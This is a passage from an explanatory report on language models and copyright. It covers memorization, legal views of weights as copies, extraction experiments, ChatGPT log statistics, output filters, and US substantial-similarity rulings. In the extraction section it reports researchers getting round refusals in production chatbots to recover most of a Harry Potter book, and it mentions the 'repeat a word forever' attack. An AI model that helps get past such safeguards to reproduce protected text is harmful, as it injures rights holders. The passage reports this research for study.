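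The line between the first two classes is hard to draw from the statute. Lemley and Cooper rely on the rule that a momentary appearance in a computer's memory is not fixation, so text passing through memory during generation is not a lasting copy. But the weights last just as long whether a passage takes one attempt or 1,000 to generate. Their argument has to be that works in the second class are not in the weights at all, and they don't say how many attempts it must take before a work counts as absent. The number of attempts also depends on the decoding procedure, so a better search method could move a work into the first class without any change to the model.

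### The case for treating all memorized text as a copy

Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann take a broader view in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They judge whether something is a copy by what people can do with it. Someone who transfers the film *Barbie* from a disc to a computer drive, at lower resolution and in another format, has still copied it, because a machine can play the film from the drive. By the same reasoning, they argue, a model is a copy of any work it has memorized if someone could reconstruct enough of the work from it.

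The methods of reconstruction that count include ones nobody has yet invented, because the Copyright Act's definition of a machine or device extends to ones "later developed". The paper's example is a set of papyrus scrolls buried by Vesuvius in AD 79, which were too fragile to unroll. They were copies even before researchers recently began to read them with scans and machine learning. Similarly, when researchers got ChatGPT to emit training text in 2023 by telling it to repeat a single word forever, the model had already memorized that text.

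Extracting a text from a model is evidence that the model contains a copy only if the prompt did not supply the text. One objection is that a clever enough prompt could "extract" anything from anything. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that one could find a *New York Times* article in the dimensions of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the article. Similarly, a chatbot's repeating a sentence quoted in its prompt does not show that the sentence is in its weights. But if the chatbot continues an article beyond the words in the prompt, the additional words came from the model.

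The Copyright Office reasons in much the same way. Weights are fixed because they are lists of numbers that do not change, and software can generate the memorized works from them. If a model can produce a protected passage that the user did not supply, the passage must exist in the weights in some form.

Under any of these views, Llama probably contains a copy of the Harry Potter book, and no one could prove that it contains one of *Sandman Slim*. The views differ on works that appear once in 1,000 attempts. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, a work is in the model if its probability is high enough to rule out coincidence, and one in 1,000 is far above that level. Lemley and Cooper agree that the model has memorized such a work in the technical sense but doubt that it holds a legal copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view fits the statute's wording better, because the statutory test is whether someone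 can reproduce the work, with no limit on the effort.

The Office's support carries less weight than it otherwise would because, as Lemley and Cooper note, it cited no case for its position, and because it issued its report only as a "pre-publication version". President Trump reportedly fired the head of the Office soon afterwards, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025) raised the possibility that the report would never become official.

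Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) reject the whole approach in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, arguing that extraction does not necessarily reveal whether a model contains a copy. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognisable image emerges only after a separate step. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no such step, since the model itself generates the text. They are more sympathetic to the idea that copyright should concern only copies that reach people, but they doubt that this is the law now, because courts have protected even unpublished letters.

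### Why a model is not a derivative work of all its training data

Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid having to prove memorization by claiming that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. In November 2023, early in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria dismissed this claim as "nonsensical". According to *The rare bug is an existential threat*, he had said that the claim would require Llama to be similar to a book by the plaintiff Sarah Silverman, an idea that "makes my head explode".

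The Ninth Circuit held in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984) that a derivative work, like a copy, must be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. Using a book to make something else is not enough, and the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had not alleged that Llama could output their books or anything close to them.

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, who sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first did little better. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their complaint but let them amend it. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, he wanted plausible facts about how the model contained compressed copies of their pictures. In August 2024 he allowed the revised claims to proceed, and did not treat storage in mathematical form as an obstacle at that stage. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) explains that the artists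 challenged both the model and its distribution, and that both claims depended on whether the model contained their works "in some manner".

Orrick decided only that the allegations were plausible. According to NYU JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he noted a claim by Stability's chief executive that a two-gigabyte file could "recreate" any picture from a collection of 100,000 gigabytes. That cannot be literally true, because the executive spoke of two billion images, which leaves about one byte for each. The model could still have memorized some of them, and researchers extracted a near-exact photograph of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz by typing her name.

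The Copyright Office reconciles the two cases by asking whether the weights retain substantial protected expression from the plaintiff's work. That test also weakens Chhabria's comparison. The numbers in a JPEG file do not resemble a photograph, just as a list of weights does not resemble a novel, so the comparison should be with the picture or text that a machine can recover from them. His ruling therefore rules out the claim about all training works but leaves open a claim about a memorized one.

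### Two ways to excuse a copy in the weights

If a court finds that a model contains a copy, the developer may still avoid liability, for example under the de minimis doctrine, which holds that trivial copying does not infringe. The doctrine may cover a model that has memorized only a short passage. Lemley and Cooper suggest that it could also cover longer texts that users cannot practically extract. Courts consider how noticeable the copied work is, and one found that showing a pinball machine in the background of a film was de minimis. A novel hidden behind effective filters might be just as hard to notice.

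No court has applied the de minimis doctrine to model weights, and a study by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz found that de minimis arguments usually fail. The argument would be weakest where a copy is easiest to prove, as with the Harry Potter text in Llama. Anyone who downloads Llama can choose the decoding procedure and run the model without the provider's filters, so Meta would have difficulty arguing that the text is inaccessible.

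A developer can also argue that any copy in the model is fair use, an argument Cooper and Grimmelmann prefer to denying that the model has reproduced anything. Courts have often excused copies inside a computer system that never reach its users. If memorized text only helps a model write new sentences, the reasons for excusing training copies apply to the weights too. But a model, unlike most training datasets, is usually a commercial product or the basis of one, and *Warhol* made commercial use more important in fair use analysis.

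Cooper and colleagues add that it is harder for a company that releases its weights to describe them as an internal, intermediate copy, because the model is then the product. Google could defend its book scans partly because it controlled what the public saw, but a developer loses that control once other people have the weights. Both arguments therefore fit closed systems better than open ones.

### Orders to destroy a model

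Besides awarding damages, a court can forbid further distribution of infringing copies or order them destroyed. The *New York Times* has asked for all GPT models that incorporate its works to be destroyed. Lemley said in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was not sure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making one on request. A developer could face legal trouble either way, but a finding that the model contains the book would give plaintiffs a stronger case for having the model destroyed.

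Lemley and Cooper think judges would have good equitable reasons to refuse, presumably including a model's many lawful uses. The milder remedies are difficult too. Developers may be unable to remove a memorized work completely from an existing model, and trying can damage the model in other ways. They also cannot simply license whatever a model has memorized, because they would first have to find it. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1 per cent of the books in a single training collection.

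A court order could stop the developer of an open model from offering the weights, but it would not delete the copies that other people had already downloaded. The copyright owner would have to pursue those people separately, and each could raise a fair use defence based on what they did with the model.

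## Estimating the chance that an output is copied, and checking for it

The company that published the 220 words never asked for the newspaper's text, so it needs to know how often a chatbot returns somebody else's wording to a user who wants something new. Most research has instead measured how much of a known book or article a determined person can get out of a model. These extraction experiments give high figures for a few famous works, while searches of real conversations give very low ones. Both can be right because very few people ask a chatbot to reproduce a book.

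### What researchers can make a model reproduce

In the usual extraction test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from a known text, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 English words. Anyone who has the model's weights can also calculate the probability of that continuation, and so can find a passage that would appear once in 1,000 attempts without running them. Cooper and colleagues did this with open models such as Llama 3.1 70B.

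*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens as the accepted minimum for a claim of memorization. Shorter matches may be luck. Even a model that gave each correct token only a 50% chance would produce a particular run of five tokens about once in 32 attempts.

Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that reported recovering as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some novels after training GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on others. The paper counted a word as recovered if it fell within any run of five matching words. It also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, and so compared each book with roughly 100 times its own length of generated text. The prompts contained detailed summaries that could include the book's own phrases, and the paper has no control runs to show how many matches arise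 by chance. Cooper, who has co-written rival measurements, still accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words. Prospective plaintiffs have asked Cooper about using the 85 to 90 per cent figure in court.

Exact matching has the opposite fault, since one changed word ends a match. Lemley and Cooper report newer research in which models produced near-verbatim copies of works that could not be extracted word for word. They think such copies are similar enough to infringe.

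Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and the providers add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied a sentence or so from the start of each book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these results:

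| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. The researchers also mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned nearly all of two of them. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and these percentages may not hold for them.

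### What ordinary users receive

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the litigation against OpenAI, where a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations with the names removed. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from the Enterprise version sold to organisations. If the company in the example has an Enterprise account, the sample contains no conversations like its own.

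OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the news publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim matches, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). In its brief on the authors' claims, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches to the 212 books in that case. The plaintiffs' experts ran their own searches, and OpenAI's briefs give their results too. Converted from percentages, the rates are:

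| Whose expert searched | Works | One match in about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News articles | 830,000 conversations |
| The *New York Times* and the Daily News group | News articles | 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 5 million |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 12.5 million |
| The Intercept | News articles | 50 million |
| OpenAI | Books | 1.4 million |
| The authors | Books | 3.5 million |

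The Intercept's expert must have searched a collection larger than 20 million, because a sample of that size cannot produce one match in 50 million. The authors' side found its 31 matches in 108 million conversations.

These counts include short matches that may not show memorization, and they leave out some kinds of copying. The longest matches that the briefs report for news articles were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 book matches had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most would therefore fail the 37-word standard for memorization, and some may be stock phrases or quotations that many writers use. The experts also looked only for the plaintiffs' own works, and the news count excludes passages that ChatGPT had lightly reworded. OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers' expert had earlier estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200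 conversations, would contain relevant outputs, though "relevant" covers more than verbatim copying.

It also matters whether someone who plans to publish an output would notice the copying. The parties' experts identified 68 alleged matches in the 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert thought the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The other five most resemble the company's case, in which staff had no reason to think of the newspaper.

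In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, which they say is unreliable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also say the final sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. The motion was still pending in September.

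Replacing those conversations would not by itself change the overall rate much. Even if the originals had contained copied text 100 times as often as the rest, the rate would be about one conversation in 90,000. The complaint about web pages is more serious, because an answer based on a fetched article can repeat the article's wording.

OpenAI's expert also ran a test with prompts about 710 of the publishers' works, chosen at random. None of the more than 68,000 outputs contained copied text. If the models had reproduced text from each work once in every 1,000 attempts, the test should have produced about 68 matches, so most of the works must be much less likely than that to appear. The test is weaker evidence about any single work, because it produced only about 96 outputs per work on average. A passage with a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in each output would be missing from all 96 about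 nine times out of ten.

The same generation of models reproduced more text when experts tried to extract it. Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts, using non-public models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot change. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each of those. More than ten million works are in dispute, so that could still be over 200,000 articles. The book authors' expert sent 5.3 million prompts, nearly all containing passages from the books, and the longest continuous passage in the outputs was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.

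All these figures concern models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and most come from a party that benefits from low numbers. But the publishers' experts found rates as low or lower in real conversations. A randomly chosen ChatGPT conversation from those years therefore seems very unlikely to have contained a long verbatim passage from the works in dispute.

### From an average to a single output

Suppose the company's staff hold 50,000 conversations with ChatGPT in a year. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, the expected number of matches is

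50,000 × 24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.06

which gives about a 6 per cent chance of meeting even one. This counts only articles owned by the publishers who sued, so the figure for all protected writing must be higher, by an unknown amount. Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 24 matches observed, another sample of the same size and kind would probably have an underlying average somewhere between 15 and 36.

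The average rate of copying is a poor guide to any particular request because it mixes recipes, homework and holiday plans with rare requests for a known text. Suppose one user in ten million asks for the words of a certain song, and the model always supplies them. A sample of 20 million conversations would contain about two copies of the song, so the overall rate would look negligible even though everyone who asked for the song received a copy. Ahmed and colleagues cite the German lawsuit over song lyrics as a case of extraction with simple prompts.

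Repetition raises the odds too. If a prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a particular passage, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one copy in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a prompt has a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing a passage from the newspaper, a person who uses it once can almost ignore the risk. A company that puts the same prompt into a template and generates 1,000 product descriptions is more likely than not to publish the passage. Rerunning the prompt ten times is a weak check, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the passage won't appear in any of the ten outputs.

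### Which outputs to check first

A model may meet a popular passage hundreds of times during training, in reviews, blogs and excerpts, and learn it as though it were an idiom, as OpenAI explains. Nothing in the training procedure separates a proverb from a much-quoted line in a protected novel. An editor with limited time should therefore start with outputs where a known text is most likely to appear:

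- answers to prompts that named a work, or asked for lyrics, a poem, a speech or a famous opening;
- drafts about books, songs or events that many people quote in the same words;
- answers for which the chatbot searched the web;
- drafts based on somebody else's text that a colleague pasted into the prompt;
- batches that staff generated from one template.

The company's article belongs high on this list if the chatbot searched the web. If the newspaper published its story after the model's training data ended, the wording cannot have come from the weights and probably came from a fetched page or pasted text. The wording of a ten-year-old story could have come from any of these sources.

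A sudden change of style may also indicate copying, as may a precise quotation or statistic that nobody requested. These are only hints, because memorized prose can read exactly like the rest of a competent draft.

### Searching for the source

The simplest check is to search the web for a distinctive phrase of about ten words, in quotation marks. Names and common expressions make poor test phrases because they return unrelated pages. An unusual combination of ordinary words works better.

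The shorter the match an editor wants to catch, the more phrases the editor has to test. Testing one ten-word phrase from every 100 words would have taken the company nine searches for its 900-word article. If the 220 matching words formed a single block, at least two of those phrases would have fallen entirely inside it. The same nine searches would miss a 37-word block about seven times in ten. To be sure of catching a block that short, the company would have to start a new phrase every 28 words, which takes 32 searches. For that many searches, a plagiarism checker is more practical because it automates the comparison.

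Exact search fails when the model has changed a word inside the test phrase. Similarity tools allow for small differences. The method that Ahmed and colleagues used is a good illustration:

1. The program finds every run of words that two texts share in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two unmatched words separate them in either text, and discards anything shorter than 20 words.
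3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discards anything shorter than 100 words.

The researchers chose the 100-word limit so that nobody could blame their results on coincidence. For an editor, missing a copied passage is worse than a false alarm, because a missed passage may lead to a lawsuit and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read, so it makes sense to stop after the 20-word filter. A 100-word limit would have excluded every match reported from the 20 million conversations except the one of 122 words.

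A score for the whole document can also miss a copied passage. According to PPC Land, the *Times* and the Daily News group identified copies of their articles in OpenAI's training data by requiring a text to contain 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences and share a run of 16 words with it. That rule suits complete copies. If an editor scored the company's article in a similar way, the 220-word block would account for only about 24 per cent of its three-word sequences, and a tool with an 80 per cent threshold would pass it. The editor should compare the texts paragraph by paragraph and check the longest shared run as well as the overall score.

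A tool can match only text that it holds, and a search engine may index only the opening of a paywalled article, while the model may have been trained on the rest. PPC Land cites reporting that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI used for training, captured paywalled articles because its software never ran the code that checks for a subscription. OpenAI replies that it did not itself bypass paywalls and that it filtered out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Two-thirds of the *Times* articles in the lawsuit date from before 1981, and articles that old may be available only in a subscription archive. For an important piece, the company can search a newspaper database or the archives of the two or three outlets that cover its subject most closely.

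Paraphrase is harder to detect than verbatim copying. A model can follow an article's structure and choice of detail while replacing most of the words, and neither exact-phrase searches nor counts of shared word sequences will reveal it. An editor can instead search for the draft's unusual facts and compare the draft with the pages that report them. Software that compares meaning can suggest possible sources, but it will also flag independently written accounts of the same event. Whether a close paraphrase takes protected expression is a legal question, and a similarity score is not enough to decide it.

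When a search finds a match, the editor should look for a common source before concluding that the model copied the newspaper. If the newspaper and the chatbot both repeated a company's press release, for example, the 220 words would appear on many sites, often with earlier dates, and the newspaper might not own the copyright in any of them. If the words appear only in the newspaper and in pages that credit it, copying is by far the most likely explanation. A continuous run of 220 words is about six times the minimum that researchers accept as proof of memorization. Forty scattered fragments of five or six words would add up to about the same total but would be almost no evidence of copying.

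A search that finds no match lowers the risk that the output is copied but does not remove it. The company can check again after editing, since an editor may add a quotation that was not in the model's draft.

### What providers' filters catch

OpenAI describes several defences against reproduction. It removes duplicate passages from its training data and adjusts the training procedure to discourage learning the quirks of single texts. It then trains the model to refuse requests for protected works. Finally, a filter checks the output as the model generates it.

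Refusal training is little help to the company in the example. It can teach a model to decline a request for a chapter of a novel, but the company asked for a new article, so there was no reason to refuse.

The output filter applies whatever the user asked. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for quickly testing whether a sequence is on a list. OpenAI's training data runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words, too many to list, so OpenAI ran internal tests to find the sequences most likely to be output and listed those. The filter should therefore protect famous passages better than an ordinary news report that the model memorized. A Bloom filter also looks up exact entries, so a single changed word may let a passage through.

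The filter's effect is uncertain. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the sample of 20 million, these logs would account for the 108 million conversations that the authors' side searched. If so, long copied passages were already rare before the filter, and the low rate is mostly due to other measures or the nature of ordinary prompts.

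Answers based on web pages need a different safeguard. OpenAI says its model limits how many words from one source can appear in a response. According to Rijo, however, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in October that ChatGPT fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. The quickest check is usually to open the links that come with such an answer and compare the wording.

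### Records of prompts and edits

If the newspaper complains a year later, the company will need to reconstruct how the 220 words reached its website. It should keep four things for each published piece:

- the whole prompt, with any earlier messages, pasted text and attached files;
- the output as it first appeared, with the date, the name and version of the model, and any web links that came with it;
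- the edited drafts, showing who changed or added what;
- the searches that staff ran, and what they found.

A later test cannot replace the original output, because providers change their models and withdraw old ones, and even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently. For example, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by the end of November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues finished testing it.

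The company also shouldn't count on the provider's logs. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations so that nobody could search them, and destroyed nearly all logs from its service for software developers. They also say that OpenAI says it does not control the Enterprise logs. The court may reject some of these accusations, but a small publisher looking for one conversation would be in a weaker position than the *New York Times*.

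The company's records of prompts and drafts may help or hurt its case. If a prompt contains none of the newspaper's text, it shows that the wording came from the provider's system, and the edited drafts show that no employee typed it in. But a prompt that includes the newspaper's article and an instruction to rewrite it shows that the company supplied the wording. The company cannot keep only the helpful records. Anderson Kill warns organisations that courts are beginning to decide when they must produce such logs, and an American litigant must suspend routine deletion of relevant documents once a lawsuit begins.

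## Testing generated text for substantial similarity

Suppose the company searches the newspaper's archive and finds the 220 words there. The match alone does not prove infringement. An American court would take three steps:

1. It asks whether the wording came from the newspaper's article, or whether the texts match by chance or because both drew on the same source. Lawyers call this question copying in fact.
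2. It sets aside everything in the newspaper's article that copyright does not protect.
3. It compares the texts and decides whether the company's article is substantially similar to the protected part of the newspaper's.

The Second Circuit combines the last two steps. A copyright owner there must prove actual copying and then substantial similarity to the protectible elements of the work. Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York set out that standard in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025).

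### Whether the words came from the newspaper

People rarely witness copying, so courts usually infer it from access (a chance to see the work) and similarities that point to copying. At this stage, even similarities in unprotected material count. If a newspaper misspells a mayor's name and a company's article repeats the misspelling, that is good evidence of copying, even though copyright doesn't protect the misspelling. When two texts are too alike for chance to explain, a court may infer access from the texts themselves.

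The company took the 220 words from the chatbot's output, so if that output was a copy of the newspaper's article, the company made a copy of a copy. Courts have long treated this as copying. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), the Second Circuit held the publisher Hearst liable for a story about the nurse Clara Barton, although Hearst had not known that the story's author had copied from somebody else's screenplay. The company will say that it had no access because nobody there had read the article, but if a chatbot takes the place of the story's author, the test is whether the model or its search tool had access to the newspaper.

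Stein accepted a similar argument against a company that runs a model. In October 2025 he held that the authors suing OpenAI had adequately alleged actual copying. Their complaint said that OpenAI had access to their books and that ChatGPT's outputs were based on them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The argument is easier to make against OpenAI than against the company in the example, because the authors alleged that OpenAI had collected the books itself. The argument from *De Acosta* still looks sound for a user who publishes an output, but Stein did not have to consider that situation.

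Access through a training dataset is easy to allege and proves little. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit abandoned a rule that let strong proof of access make up for weaker similarity. One of its reasons was that access means less when so much is available online. That reasoning applies more strongly to a dataset of trillions of words, which contains millions of articles that the model will never reproduce. Evidence of copying therefore has to come mainly from the length and peculiarity of the match.

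Independent creation is a complete defence. If two people write the same sentence without copying, neither infringes the other's copyright. The company could argue this if the model's training ended before the newspaper published its article, the chatbot did not search the web, and nobody pasted the article into the prompt. Coincidence is also believable for a short sentence that gives a football score, but not for 220 words of ordinary reporting.

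A related doctrine, subconscious copying, comes from music cases. In 1976 a federal judge in New York found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", although he accepted that Harrison had not done so deliberately. The doctrine fits an editor who read the newspaper last year and has forgotten it, but not staff who never read it.

Infringement requires no knowledge, so the newspaper only has to trace the words from its article to the company's website. Comparing the model to a person who copies subconsciously would not help a court, although the Harrison case does show that an honest denial is not enough to avoid liability.

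### Removing facts, ideas and stock elements

A newspaper that has proved copying must still show that the company took something it owns. Before comparing the texts, a court therefore discounts several kinds of material:

- facts, such as the date of a flood and the number of houses it damaged;
- ideas and themes, such as the thought that the council ignored a warning;
- stock elements, which nearly any treatment of the subject would include, such as rescue boats and an official who promises an inquiry;
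- wording that merges with a fact because there are few other ways to put it, such as "the bridge reopens on Monday";
- other people's words, such as quotations from an interview or a press release.

After the facts are excluded, copyright in a news article mostly protects the reporter's own sentences, but it can also protect the way the reporter chose and ordered the facts. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court denied protection to an alphabetical telephone directory but accepted that a compilation of facts can be original. *New York Times v. Microsoft* quotes *Feist*'s explanation that a writer who "clothes facts with an original collocation of words" may own those words, though anyone may copy the facts.

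Much more of a work remains after filtering if it is fiction. A novel's events are the author's inventions, so a summary of them is not a summary of facts in the legal sense. The novel's characters, setting and plot can all be protected if the author has developed them far enough.

Judge Learned Hand described the difficulty of separating ideas from protected expression in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). One can describe a play in more and more general terms until only its theme or title is left. At some point the description stops containing protected expression and contains only ideas, but Hand thought nobody would ever be able to say exactly where. A scene-by-scene retelling plainly contains protected expression, while "Noble families fight over a throne" is plainly just an idea.

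### Comparing what is left

US courts compare works differently depending on the circuit. Lemley and Cooper summarise the Ninth Circuit's approach as an extrinsic test of objective similarity and an intrinsic test of how a lay observer responds. A plaintiff must satisfy both. The Second Circuit normally applies an ordinary observer test, but it applies a "more discerning" observer test when a work mixes protected and unprotected elements.

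| Test | Question for the court | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic (Ninth Circuit) | Do specific protected elements match, such as wording, plot, dialogue, characters and sequence of events? | A judge can decide before trial, with expert evidence |
| Intrinsic (Ninth Circuit) | Would an ordinary reader find the works similar in their total concept and feel? | The jury |
| Ordinary observer (Second Circuit) | Would an average reader overlook the differences and conclude that one work was copied from the other? | The jury, unless only one answer is reasonable |
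| More discerning observer (Second Circuit) | Are the works substantially similar in their protected elements alone? | The jury, unless only one answer is reasonable |

The choice of test will seldom matter for long verbatim passages. In his October 2025 ruling on novels, Stein applied the more discerning test and added in a footnote that the ordinary test would have led to the same result, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

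The tests are least predictable for paraphrase. A judge who strictly filters out unprotected elements may find that nothing protected remains once the wording has changed. But judges also consider a work's overall impression, which depends partly on unprotected elements. They try to reconcile the two approaches by protecting an original selection and arrangement, even if no element is protected on its own. This is reasonable, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever compares the works.

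### Why no number of words is safe

US courts do not apply any of the word limits for copying that circulate in publishing folklore. A fixed limit would ignore what the words are. Thirty words of directions to a car park may contain no protected expression, while 30 words from a short poem may be most of the poem.

Courts consider the importance of the copied words as well as their number. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected a magazine's fair use defense for printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished, book-length memoirs, partly because the magazine had chosen the most valuable passages. Courts also weigh importance when they decide whether two works are similar. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup (ECJ), the judge in the case against Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, declined to treat any percentage of copied text as decisive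 and said that taking the "heart" of a work may be enough.

A publisher can also misjudge the proportion copied by measuring it against its own text instead of the source. The 220 words are about a quarter of the company's article, but the relevant figure is their share of the newspaper's article. That share would be more than a third if the newspaper's article were a 600-word report, and about 2.4 per cent if it were a 9,000-word feature. Adding 5,000 original words to the company's article would not change it.

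Trivial copying does not infringe, and copyright does not protect names, titles or short phrases, but no fixed word count sets the minimum for infringement. The 37-word standard that researchers use for memorization is meant to rule out coincidence, so it does not set that minimum either. A 40-word match may prove copying even if all 40 words are a quotation that the work's author did not write.

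### What courts have said about summaries of news

The clearest ruling in favour of AI companies came on 4 April 2025 in *New York Times v. Microsoft*. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, had complained that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot produced what it called abridgments of its articles. These were detailed summaries, usually in bullet points. Judge Stein found that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. He held that they were not substantially similar as a matter of law and dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Center cannot bring it again in that court.

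Most rulings on outputs so far have decided only whether a claim could proceed. This ruling came at the same early stage, but it settled that the outputs in the exhibit were not similar, because Stein thought no reasonable jury could find that they were. He dismissed only a claim by one publisher about one set of outputs, after examining how those outputs were written, so the ruling does not clear every news summary. OpenAI (2026) described it more broadly in its September brief in the news cases, telling Stein that he had already rejected "News Plaintiffs' claim" about summaries of facts.

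The *New York Times* attached to its complaint an exhibit of 100 GPT-4 outputs, each prompted with a short snippet from the beginning of an article, according to *Generative AI*, a tracker kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The newspaper said the outputs repeated its articles verbatim or nearly verbatim. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. OpenAI did not ask Judge Stein to dismiss the direct infringement claim on the ground that the outputs were dissimilar to the articles.

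Stein did examine the passages when he ruled on another claim by the *Times* and the Daily News group, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the distribution of copies that have lost their copyright notices. He held that this claim requires a complete or nearly complete copy of a work, and that the outputs were only excerpts, most of which broke off in the middle of a sentence. This holding offers publishers little reassurance. Stein noted that somebody who reproduces part of an article may still be liable on other grounds, and ordinary infringement is the obvious one.

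In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court considered a mixture of copying and rewriting in a suit by Condé Nast and other publishers against Cohere. The suit concerned Cohere's Command models, which can search the web and use the results in their answers. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), 50 of the 75 outputs the publishers attached reproduced articles verbatim, and the other 25 combined verbatim copying with close paraphrase.

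Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the part of the claim about "substitutive summaries", meaning summaries that people might read instead of the articles. It argued that Command put facts into original sentences and copied very little of the publishers' wording. According to the law firm Miller Johnson (2025), McMahon found the claim plausible and let it proceed because some outputs allegedly copied entire paragraphs.

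The ruling shows that calling an output a summary does not protect it. It offers much less guidance on genuine summaries, because the outputs McMahon considered contained so much verbatim text. *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* suggests that Cohere may have meant other outputs without copied passages. If those resemble the bullet points in the *Mother Jones* case, Cohere could still win on them later.

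The *Cohere* case also shows how web search affects proof of copying in fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) reports that with search off, Command often invented an article when a user asked for a particular one, and attached the publisher's name to it. An invented article may give the publisher a trademark claim, but it does not infringe the copyright in an article it does not resemble. With search on, the publisher can point to the page the system fetched.

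### What Stein said about summaries of novels

Stein reached a different result on fiction on 27 October 2025, when he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. His opinion reproduced two outputs, a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He wrote that the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". A reasonable jury could also find the sequel outline similar, because it used Martin's setting, plot and characters.

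OpenAI compared the summary to the bullet points about *Mother Jones* articles, but Stein answered that the bullet points repeated only facts and other unprotected elements. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, most of the other outputs before him were "significantly less detailed" than the two he quoted. He did not need to assess each one, because a few plausible examples were enough for the claim to survive. He expressed no view on fair use.

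Law professor Matthew Sag attacked Stein's ruling in comments quoted in Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* (2025). Stein had relied on two earlier cases about works that retold fiction in detail, a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* and a set of children's books based on famous novels. Stein admitted that ChatGPT's summaries were less detailed. Its summary of the 694-page *A Game of Thrones* had fewer than 580 words. Wikipedia's plot summary covers much the same ground in about 800 words. Sag fears that the ruling would put thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk.

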